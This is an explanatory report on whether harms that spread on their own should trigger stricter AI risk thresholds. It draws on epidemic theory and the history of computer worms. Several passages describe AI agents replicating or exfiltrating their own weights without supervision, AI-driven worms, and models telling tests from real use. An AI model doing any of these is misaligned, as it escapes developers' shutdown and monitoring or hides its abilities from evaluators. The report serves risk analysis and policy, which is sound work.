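# Self-propagating versus bounded harms as a basis for AI risk thresholds

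## What separates a self-propagating harm from a bounded one?

An AI risk threshold is a limit that a developer or government sets in advance. If an AI system crosses it, the developer must add stronger safeguards or hold the system back. Most thresholds concern what a system can do in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or hacking. They could also depend on whether a harm ends with the act that caused it or continues by making copies of itself.

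A fraudster might use a chatbot to write the messages for a romance scam. A victim who believes them and sends money may be ruined, but the fraudster has to do more work to reach a second victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes romance scams and phishing emails among the uses of AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those losses averaged about $40,000 a complaint and came from a great many separate deceptions.

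On the evening of November 2, 1988, someone released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another and, unlike a virus, needs no other program to carry it. Within 24 hours, this one had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). It spread without anyone breaking into those machines one by one.

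Fraud is a bounded harm. The damage is limited to the use of the AI system that caused it, so the total grows only with the number of uses. A computer worm is a self-propagating harm because it copies itself, and one release can reach many victims without further action by the person who released it.

The distinction between self-propagating and bounded harms is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines because they all might replicate: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He was much less worried about replication on computer networks, which he thought could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. Joy was therefore already separating how far a harm spreads from how much damage each copy does.

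Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) drew the distinction more formally in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They separate "localized non-spreading impacts" from propagating impacts that end in irreversible and widespread damage. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, because a miscalculation can do only limited damage. Where harm could propagate through a whole system and destroy it, they want the people proposing the action to show that it is safe. They classify small amounts of nuclear power as a local risk and genetically modified crops as a propagating one, since crops can cross with wild plants. The crop example is contentious, and the second category combines propagation with irreversibility, which don't always occur together. For example, a computer worm that administrators clean up in a week has spread without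 doing irreversible damage.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A distinction like this might matter in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR.

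They usually work through conditional promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer promises to add tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. Some of the safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. Others stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, for instance by training the model to refuse or by limiting who gets access.

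An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Evaluators can't directly test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so they look for substitute tasks. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. One would check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A model is presumably far from the threshold if it fails much easier tests. Once it passes the hardest one, its developer has no practical way to rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations can also miss dangerous abilities because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

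Karnofsky's list shows that a threshold can be set without reference to spread. He looked for capabilities with a nontrivial likelihood of causing a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of causing one costing more than $10 billion. Six made the list, including advising a nonexpert on a biological or chemical weapon and speeding up the discovery of software flaws, but self-replication did not. Karnofsky leaves out fraud on the grounds that, if AI made it much easier, early incidents might push banks to invest in detection before the damage grew too large. This conjecture can't yet be tested against the FBI's figures, because 2025 is the first year for which the bureau has reported AI-related losses. But many bounded harms do come as a series of incidents, which leaves people time to respond.

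### What can spread

It matters what exactly is doing the spreading, because the developer has different means of stopping it in each case.

A harm may propagate because the model copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication, usually called autonomous replication, as an AI agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. Self-exfiltration is narrower, because it only requires the system to copy its own weights out of the computers where its developer keeps them, even if the copy never runs. The description of replication in METR's survey is more demanding, since the model must also manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep going. A model could therefore meet the first definition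 of self-replication and fall well short of METR's, which makes a threshold harder to write.

Something that a person makes with the model's help, such as a worm or a pathogen, can also spread. The model itself does not spread in this case. Its contribution is uplift, the amount it adds to what the person could do without it. For worms, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which are methods of attack that work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive remote control and need no action by the victim. A developer can refuse to help with such work or close the user's account, but switching off the model after the worm is released does not stop it.

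An AI worm can also be a self-replicating AI agent. The worm uses a language model to decide how to spread, and if each copy carries that model along, the model replicates too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) therefore distinguishes the two cases by whether a person deliberately launches the worm or an AI agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. The technical ability could be identical in both cases. The difference is the model's propensity, or how likely it is to do such a thing unprompted, which a test of ability alone doesn't measure.

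A false story propagates only if it persuades readers to pass it on. A reader might also be another AI system that processes text and sends it onward. Karnofsky's threshold for persuasion is based on how many people change their view or act differently per dollar spent, which measures a bounded effect. A message could score very well on this measure even if nobody who saw it passed it on.

### A difference of degree

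Actual cases blur the distinction between the two kinds of harm, most obviously because a bounded harm can be enormous when a system is widely used. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If those systems shared a flaw that gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, it would affect 7,000 people a week, more than the number of computers the 1988 worm hit in a day. Nothing would be copying itself, since each case would be a separate use, and the companies could end the harm by correcting the models on their own servers. If the flaw were in an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the harm would also be hard to stop, because the developer cannot recall the model.

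A harm that can propagate itself may still fail to spread. A worm, for example, goes no further if it finds no vulnerable machine. Spread can keep growing only if the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes, is above 1. Taleb and colleagues warn about propagation, but they also describe several things that limit it. Oceans and deserts act as barriers, harmful variants in traditional crop breeding tend to die out locally, and some very lethal pathogens kill their hosts before the hosts can infect anyone else. Taleb and colleagues also consider scale, since they would apply the strict rule to nuclear power in large quantities.

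Other cases fall between the two. If the fraudster's victim loses control of an email account and the scam then goes out automatically to everyone in the address book, part of the harm propagates. But if hardly any of the contacts fall for it, the total harm will be much like that of an ordinary fraud. Similarly, an AI agent that copies itself onto ten idle servers and does nothing else has replicated, but the only harm so far is some stolen computing time.

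*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication is different in kind because other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks, whereas reliable autonomous replication would put a system beyond the reach of measures such as monitoring its use or shutting down servers. This is a serious point, but it is mainly about whether anyone can still stop the harm, and publishing a model's weights can also remove that ability. The argument also depends on replication being reliable. An agent whose copies break down within the hour has not escaped those measures, so the difference in kind, if there is one, appears only when replication is highly reliable.

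### Linearity and reach

Among existing classifications of AI risk, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closest to covering the distinction between self-propagating and bounded harms. It describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. Five of these are intent, competency, entity (whether people or AI systems cause the harm), polarity (one agent or several) and order (direct or knock-on effects). The names of the other two, linearity and reach, suggest that they capture spread.

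Linearity describes how a cause leads to harm. On a linear path, one step leads to the next. A non-linear path has feedback loops or cascades, as when a small disruption in a tightly run supply chain causes a disproportionately large collapse. Chin draws here on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. Reach describes who is harmed. An internalized risk mostly affects those directly involved in the activity, while an externalized risk spills over to third parties. Chin pairs each risk with a historical precedent.

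| Risk | Linearity | Reach | Precedent in Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Linear | Internalized | US anthrax attacks, 2001 |
| Cyber offence | Linear | Internalized | Stuxnet worm, 2010 |
| Sudden loss of control | Linear | Internalized | Chilean coup, 1973 |
| Gradual loss of control | Non-linear | Internalized | US stock market "flash crash", 2010 |
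| Environmental risk | Linear | Externalized | Ozone depletion |
| Geopolitical risk | Non-linear | Externalized | Cold War |

The top two rows each combine bounded and self-propagating harms. The anthrax attacks killed five people and infected 17 others, and anthrax of that kind does not pass from person to person. A contagious engineered virus would go in the same row with the same coding, although Chin's diagram of the biological pathway allows for a pandemic. The cyber offence row likewise covers both a break-in at one company and a worm. Its precedent, Stuxnet, is a borderline case because it copied itself, but the damage Chin reports is the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges at one Iranian enrichment plant.

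The coding is defensible because the path from a capable model to an attacker to a release is fairly direct, and "linear" describes that path. But the label leaves out the loop that begins after the release, when each case produces more cases. Reach doesn't capture this loop either, since carbon emissions harm third parties all over the world without copying themselves. The omission matters because Chin recommends measures for each label. The recommendation for linear risks is traditional risk management, so a contagious pathogen would get the same general advice as a poison.

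Chin says that the choice of dimensions is subjective, that others may be useful, and that the analysis assigns no probabilities or severities. Chin also mentions traits used in European guidance on AI, including high velocity, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal, which are closer to describing self-propagation. Spread would need its own dimension, which would record whether one release goes on to cause new cases without further help.

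### The question for thresholds

Classifying a harm as self-propagating or bounded matters here only if it would change a decision, and that depends on what a threshold is supposed to limit. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as does *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A capability threshold specifies neither. It is what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls an "imperfect proxy", because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared.

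The alternative is a risk threshold, which directly limits the amount of risk allowed. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions this way. They propose that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would become too high. Practice has been looser than this, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework put no numerical probability on any specific risk, though it describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

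Suppose a developer will accept an expected loss of $10 million a year from one kind of misuse. If the misuse is bounded and would cost $100 million, the developer can tolerate a 10% chance of it each year. If it could spread and cost $10 billion, the tolerable chance falls to 0.1%. The developer might then require safeguards at a lower level of ability, perhaps when a model can help a trained specialist, well before it can help a novice, or act on weaker evidence of that ability.

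The size of a $10 billion loss is enough to justify stricter treatment, whether the harm is self-propagating or bounded. The harder question is whether a capability that spreads should trigger stricter rules at a lower level of ability or probability, even after the developer has counted its expected damage. That would make sense if spread made the $10 billion estimate unreliable or left no time to correct a mistake. Otherwise, thresholds based on size and reversibility would already cover self-propagating harms, and a separate category for them would add little.

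## What does epidemic theory say about harms that spread?

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak with the reproduction number, R, and the generation time, the average delay between a case and the cases it causes. If R is 2 and the generation time is five days, one case leads to two new cases after five days, four more after ten, and about a million in the twentieth generation, after 100 days. With a generation time of one hour, the same growth takes 20 hours.

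The doubling time equals the generation time multiplied by ln 2 / ln R. At an R of 2, new cases double every generation. At 1.1, doubling takes a little over seven generations, or about 36 days for the slower disease. So R determines whether an outbreak keeps growing, and the generation time largely determines how much time there is to respond.

R also depends on the surroundings. Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value in a population where everyone is susceptible, and the actual value falls as people become immune or avoid each other. Similarly, the R of a computer worm depends on how many vulnerable machines it can reach and how quickly their owners repair them.

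### Dying out or taking off

Averages do not show the role of chance in the first few cases. Mathematicians model this chance with a branching process, in which each case causes a random number of new cases, and each of those does the same. Francis Galton studied such a process in the nineteenth century to find out why aristocratic surnames disappeared.

When R is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out. The first case causes R new cases on average, those cause R² more, and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1−R). That total is 10 cases at an R of 0.9 and 100 cases at 0.99. A bounded harm has an R of zero, so its total is always one. A harm with an R of 0.2 is hardly different, since its expected total is 1.25. Propagation greatly increases the expected total only as R approaches 1, where a small error in estimating R can change that total tenfold.

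The typical outbreak is much smaller than the average one. The number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution when each case has many independent and individually unlikely chances to infect someone. Under that distribution, with an R of 0.9, about 41% of outbreaks end with the first case and more than half have at most two cases, but a few long chains of infection bring the average up to 10 cases.

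When R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows until hosts run short. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. If that case infects n others, the outbreak dies out only if the chains from all n die out, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the Poisson distribution of n gives q = e^(−R(1−q)), and q is the smallest solution.

| R | Expected total from one case | Chance of dying out early | Share of population infected if it takes off |
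|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% | – |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% | – |
| 1.1 | Depends on population | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | Depends on population | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | Depends on population | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | Depends on population | 6% | 94% |

The last column applies to a large population in which everyone mixes evenly and nobody catches the infection twice.

Luck matters mostly at the start of an outbreak. At an R of 1.1, an outbreak that starts with one case has an 82% chance of dying out, but one that starts with 20 cases has only a 2% chance. A few early releases that fail to spread are weak evidence of safety, because five separate single-case releases at this R would all die out 38% of the time.

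### A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse an AI system and a safeguard stops 99% of them, so ten get through. If the harm is bounded and each successful attempt costs $1 million, the safeguard also reduces the loss by 99%, from $1 billion to $10 million.

If the harm spreads with an R of 1.1, each of the ten attempts has about an 18% chance of causing a large outbreak. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all ten die out is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. The chance of at least one large outbreak is still about 86%, compared with near certainty without the safeguard.

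The expected number of outbreaks does fall by 99%, from 180 to 1.8. If each outbreak would occur in a separate population, the total harm falls by about as much as in the bounded case. But outbreaks in the same population draw on the same hosts. After one of them has infected 18% of the population, R for the next falls to about 0.9, so the next one dies out. Most of the outbreaks counted as prevented in a single population would therefore not have happened even without the safeguard.

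The result also depends on whether the ten attempts are independent. If they exploit the same weakness and all succeed or fail together, the chance of an outbreak is 18%. Real attempts probably fall between full independence and this case, since a repair made after one may stop the others.

If the attempts are independent, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.94% of them to reduce the chance of an outbreak to 10%. Slowing the spread could work better. If faster repairs reduced R from 1.1 to 0.9, the ten attempts that got through would cause about 100 cases in total and no large outbreak. The share of attempts a developer blocks can therefore be a poor measure of the remaining risk when a harm spreads.

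### Superspreading

Real infections usually spread less evenly than a Poisson distribution implies. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues studied contact-tracing data from eight diseases and found that a few people often infected many others while most infected few or none. When they added this variation to a branching process, outbreaks died out more often, but those that survived grew faster. Isolating some cases completely also worked better than partly reducing everyone's infectiousness for the same total reduction.

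About 10% of COVID-19 cases might have caused 80% of transmission. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* reached this estimate by fitting a branching process to the number of imported and local cases in each affected country. It assumed an R₀ of 2.5, which gave a best estimate of 0.1 for the dispersion parameter (lower values mean more uneven transmission).

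With those values, about 72% of infected people infect nobody, and a single imported case has only a 14% chance of starting a large outbreak. Under a Poisson distribution with the same R₀, the chance would be 89%. Ten imported cases would have a 78% chance of starting at least one large outbreak. A country could therefore have several imported cases without a large outbreak and wrongly conclude that the disease spreads poorly.

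Exactly how unevenly people transmit infections is uncertain. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a systematic review in which 21 of 26 studies found significant variation between individuals, but their estimates of the share of people responsible for 80% of infections ranged from 1% to 38%.

An R₀ below 1 rules out endless growth, but *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can still occur. Uneven transmission leaves the expected total number of cases at 1/(1−R) but makes individual outbreaks vary more around it. At an R of 0.9 and a dispersion parameter of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 95 cases, compared with 30 under a Poisson distribution.

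### Computer viruses and networks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, applied epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. They placed a standard model on a network of computers that exchange programs. An imperfect defence could still prevent widespread infection, they concluded, if it kept the rate of spread below the epidemic threshold, the level at which an infection can sustain itself. (This has nothing to do with a capability threshold.)

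*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) compared the theory with incidents in a large group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. The successful ones spread more slowly than exponentially, which Kephart and White explained by people swapping software mostly within local groups. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) also reported that viruses were much less common than many people had claimed, and that central reporting helped organisations contain them.

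It was still unclear why some computer viruses survived for a long time without ever becoming common. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, analysed 814 viruses recorded between February 1996 and March 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The rest had characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months if they infected documents or the part of a disk that starts the computer, and six to nine months if they infected program files, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. In the standard model, a virus can persist at such low levels only if its rate of spread is barely above the epidemic threshold, and it seemed unlikely that this was true of every surviving virus.

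Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that the explanation lay in the structure of the network. In a scale-free network, most computers have few connections, but a small number of hubs have very many. Hubs are easy to infect and pass the infection to many others. In their model, a cured computer can catch the same virus again, and λ is the rate of infection along a connection divided by the rate of cure. If every computer had six connections, an infection would die out when λ was below an epidemic threshold of roughly 1/6. In a very large scale-free network with an average of six connections per computer, that threshold disappears, so an infection can persist at any λ above zero.

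Without a threshold, a slow-spreading infection is hard to eradicate, but it can still be rare. In their approximation, the infected share of the network is 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is about 7% when λ is 0.1 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05.

Other researchers soon qualified the result. Robert May and Alun Lloyd showed that a scale-free network of finite size does have a positive epidemic threshold, as the review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* recounts. Lloyd also objected, in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, that the model depended on reinfection, whereas people usually become immune to a virus after recovering. A properly repaired computer is similarly protected. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's follow-up paper, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, found that epidemics behave as they do on ordinary networks once very well-connected computers are rare enough.

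Most of these 1990s viruses relied on people to share files, disks or email attachments, while some later worms contacted machines directly and spread much faster. The low R among these viruses therefore doesn't show that other malicious software would also have a low R.

### How large are the largest outbreaks?

A developer deciding how much risk to accept also needs to know how bad the worst outcomes could be. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. Three epidemics, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu, account for nearly three-quarters of the deaths in their table.

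They concluded that the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an epidemic exceeding a given death toll falls as a power of that toll. They estimated that about a quarter of the epidemics that reach an already large death toll also reach ten times that toll. A distribution with a tail this fat has an infinite mean, so the average death toll of past epidemics does not converge, however many are recorded.

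An epidemic's death toll can't exceed the world's population, so Cirillo and Taleb transformed the data to have no upper limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back using a world population of 7.7 billion. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this method gave a "shadow mean" of 20.1 million deaths, compared with an observed mean of 13.9 million. They argue that averages from ordinary epidemic models are unsuitable for planning against such events, and that comparisons with car accidents or falls from ladders are misleading because those deaths don't multiply.

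Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, replied that the 72 epidemics were a sample with "astounding selection bias". Historians have recorded the most famous outbreaks and missed many others. For example, the earliest epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa in the data is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that thousands of outbreaks might each have killed more than 1,000 people.

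Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that anyone studying extremes has to select extreme events, and that missing small outbreaks would hardly affect the tail. The original analysis had also varied every death toll by up to 20% and removed up to seven epidemics at random, and the estimated tail stayed fat each time. This is a good answer to the complaint about small outbreaks and imprecise figures, but it is less convincing about large epidemics that nobody recorded, because resampling a biased list can't restore what is missing from it.

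Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, made that point and gave examples. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Corral's main objection was that a log-normal distribution, which is also very skewed but has a finite mean, fits the data about as well. When Corral simulated sets of 72 epidemics from the log-normal distribution, Cirillo and Taleb's tests could not distinguish them from the historical record.

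An epidemic's expected death toll depends heavily on the distribution used to estimate it. Corral asked how many people an epidemic would be expected to kill in total once it had killed a million. The answer is about 21 million based on the 18 historical epidemics of that size, about 109 million under the fitted log-normal distribution, and infinite under the fitted power law. Limiting deaths to the world population makes the power-law estimate finite, but *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) shows that the mean then depends on how the limit is imposed, which is an arbitrary choice.

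A larger dataset offers some support for the fat tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They measured intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world population, which needs no artificial limit. Epidemics ten times as intense were about a fifth as common. But log-normal data can also look like a power law over a limited range, so this result doesn't settle Corral's objection. The dataset also leaves out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so its tail mostly reflects epidemics in a world with fewer defences.

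Branching theory gives another reason to expect fat tails. Corral notes that the distribution of outbreak sizes has a thin tail when R is below 1 and follows a power law when R is exactly 1. People may push real epidemics towards R = 1 by taking precautions as deaths rise and relaxing them as deaths fall. This is plausible, but Corral calls the scenario highly idealized and doesn't treat it as a substitute for evidence.

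Whichever distribution is right, past averages are a poor guide to the worst epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb say that war casualties and losses from business failures such as fraud and system breakdowns are also this erratic. A fat tail is therefore a reason for caution about a spreading harm, but it doesn't neatly separate spreading harms from bounded ones.

### Where the models fail

A branching process assumes an unlimited number of hosts. This is reasonable for the first few cases but not later, when many contacts are already infected or immune. At an R₀ of 2, growth in new cases stops once half the population has been infected, although the infections already under way carry the total to about 80%. The number of hosts matters at least as much as R for the final damage, because an infection confined to 500 machines can't affect more than 500, however fast it spreads.

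Uneven contacts also make a single R misleading. If the people who infect the most others are also the most exposed, they tend to catch the disease early, and the outbreak slows once they are immune. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* points out that the outbreak needn't slow this way if superspreaders are more infectious for biological reasons, because they may be no more likely than anyone else to catch the disease. Two outbreaks could therefore start with the same R and the same variation in how many people each case infects, but slow down at different times.

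Small errors in R grow with every generation. Starting from one case, the tenth generation contains about 1,000 cases if R is 2, but 357 if it is 1.8 and 2,656 if it is 2.2. The average of the high and low figures is about 1,500, so uncertainty about R raises the expected number of cases as well as widening the range. Taleb and colleagues generalize this argument, showing that fairly ordinary uncertainty about growth rates can produce a fat tail. Their formula assumes unchecked growth, but in practice the supply of hosts limits the effect.

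Changes in behaviour are harder to model because people respond both to the outbreak and to forecasts about it. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends the most alarming early projections as descriptions of what would happen without any intervention. A dire forecast may lead people to stay at home and so prevent the deaths it predicted. When fewer people die than forecast, it is therefore difficult to tell whether the warning worked or the model was wrong.

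Epidemic forecasts can be badly wrong even over short periods. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a model that predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Some models did badly even at predicting the next day's deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams, looking one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts were generally worst when cases were changing quickly. During the growth phases of three major waves, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell within ranges that should have contained 95% of them. These teams had regular case reports for a disease that was already circulating. Nobody would have such data before the first release of a new self-propagating harm.

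## How much damage have computer worms done, and what stopped them?

The history of computer worms fills part of this gap, because people have released many worms and researchers measured some while they were still spreading. Defenders stopped several. Luck, a choice by the worm's author or a shortage of vulnerable machines limited others.

### Morris and Code Red

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the 1988 worm. According to *The day computer security turned real*, he expected it to spread far more slowly than it did and to cause no real problems. But it kept reinfecting the same machines until many were too overloaded to work. Eugene Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* puts the number of affected machines at 3,000 to 6,000. The FBI's estimate of 6,000 is at the top of that range.

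Researchers at Berkeley published a first set of fixes less than 12 hours after the worm appeared. Some sites had already disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which delayed the fixes from reaching them. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The auditors found lost computing and staff time but apparently no permanent damage. They also warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, so the harm was limited in large part because of what Morris had chosen to leave out.

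Code Red infected machines running Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. The first version spread slowly because of a programming mistake. A corrected version appeared on July 19 and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown measured this in *Code-Red* by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. At its peak, the worm infected 2,000 machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to start attacking the White House website instead.

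Microsoft had released a patch more than three weeks before the Code Red outbreak of July 19, and news reports warned that the worm would return on August 1. Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day to see whether their owners had patched them. Only about 32% had the patch by the end of July. Code Red then infected about 275,000 machines on August 1, and its growth slowed as fewer vulnerable machines remained. The patched share rose to 64% only after this second outbreak began.

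Patching a third of machines does little to slow a worm like Code Red. If its doubling time was 37 minutes with no machines patched, patching 32% would lengthen it only to about 54 minutes. Patching can still halt a traditional worm if enough people do it, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) argues that this is not true of AI worms.

### Slammer

Slammer began spreading on January 25, 2003, too fast for defenders to react. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. At that pace, one infected machine could lead to 75,000 in about two and a half minutes. The actual spread was slower because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes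 and at least 75,000 machines in total.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Luckily, the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Blocking it relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and installing it in advance would have prevented the infections.

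The Slammer worm carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the network congestion it caused was enough alone to disrupt flights and elections. The congestion also disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red but infected perhaps a fifth as many machines, because fewer were running the vulnerable software. Its speed is therefore a poor guide to how much total damage it could do. Speed matters more in determining which defences could work, and Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic ones could limit a worm this fast.

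### Conficker

A Ukrainian criminal group released the Conficker worm in 2008. According to John Halstead and Luca Righetti in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, it infected about 10 million machines, which the group could then command as a network.

The defence took months. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed what became the Conficker Working Group. They blocked the web addresses the worm was supposed to contact for instructions. This made it hard for the criminals to use the infected machines but didn't clean them, and millions remained infected for years.

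The group never used Conficker for a major attack. Halstead and Righetti cite reporting that the worm had attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". The damage was mostly the effort people spent cleaning machines and guarding against an attack, and there is no reliable total for that. If the group had been less afraid of arrest, the same number of infections could have done far more harm.

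### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. North Korea apparently used them in WannaCry, a worm released in May to collect ransoms, and Russia used them in NotPetya, a worm released in June to damage Ukraine. Both worms encrypted victims' data and exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March.

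WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in around seven hours, doubling in number roughly every 1.2 hours. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, then paid a small fee to register a web address he had found in its code. This turned out to activate a kill switch, because the worm checked whether the address was active and, if it was, left the victim's files alone.

Some machines couldn't reach the address, so encryption continued, but much more slowly. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 million to 16 million infections, but its count includes repeated infections of the same machine. Nobody has established why the worm's makers included the switch. Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before its makers meant to release it.

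NotPetya infected perhaps 670,000 machines. This number is uncertain because it is based on one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine and the assumption that Ukraine had three-quarters of all infections. A Ukrainian official said the worm wiped a tenth of the country's computers.

No kill switch limited NotPetya, but it spread less widely than it might have because it moved within the networks it entered, rather than from one network to another across the open internet. It still crossed borders through the networks of multinational companies. At the shipping company Maersk, just one computer in the Ukrainian operation had the Ukrainian software that delivered NotPetya, yet the company came close to losing all its data. A crucial backup in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

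### Worms in software repositories

Since 2025, worms have also spread through repositories, the public libraries from which programmers download ready-made pieces of software called packages. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main repository for the programming language JavaScript. It stole the login details of developers who installed an infected package and used those details to infect the packages those developers maintained.

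The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages within about ten days. GitHub, the company that runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads containing the worm. Few earlier defenders had such a central point of control. But deleting a package couldn't recover login details the worm had already stolen, and a new version spread that November. The number of packages is also a poor measure of the damage, since one package may have a handful of users or millions.

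### How reliable are the damage figures?

Published damage totals for the older worms are mostly unreliable. Halstead and Righetti examined researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 21 cyberattacks since 1998, each with a claimed cost above $800 million. Seventeen were worms, including SoBig (2003), with claimed damage of $65 billion, and MyDoom (2004), with $67 billion.

Johansmeyer warns that almost none of his sources explain their methods. Where they disagreed, he chose the highest figure, because he wanted to show that even on generous estimates, cyberattacks cost less than many people claim. Estimates for SoBig at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source put the cost of Melissa, a 1999 worm, at more than $1 billion, but the figure in its creator's plea agreement was only "over $80M".

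Many of the largest early damage estimates came from Mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret and stood to gain from publicity. Its data imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same period, losses grew 1.6-fold in a survey that the FBI ran with the Computer Security Institute. Using the survey's growth rate, Halstead and Righetti get about $4 billion for 2003 instead of $120 billion. They would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

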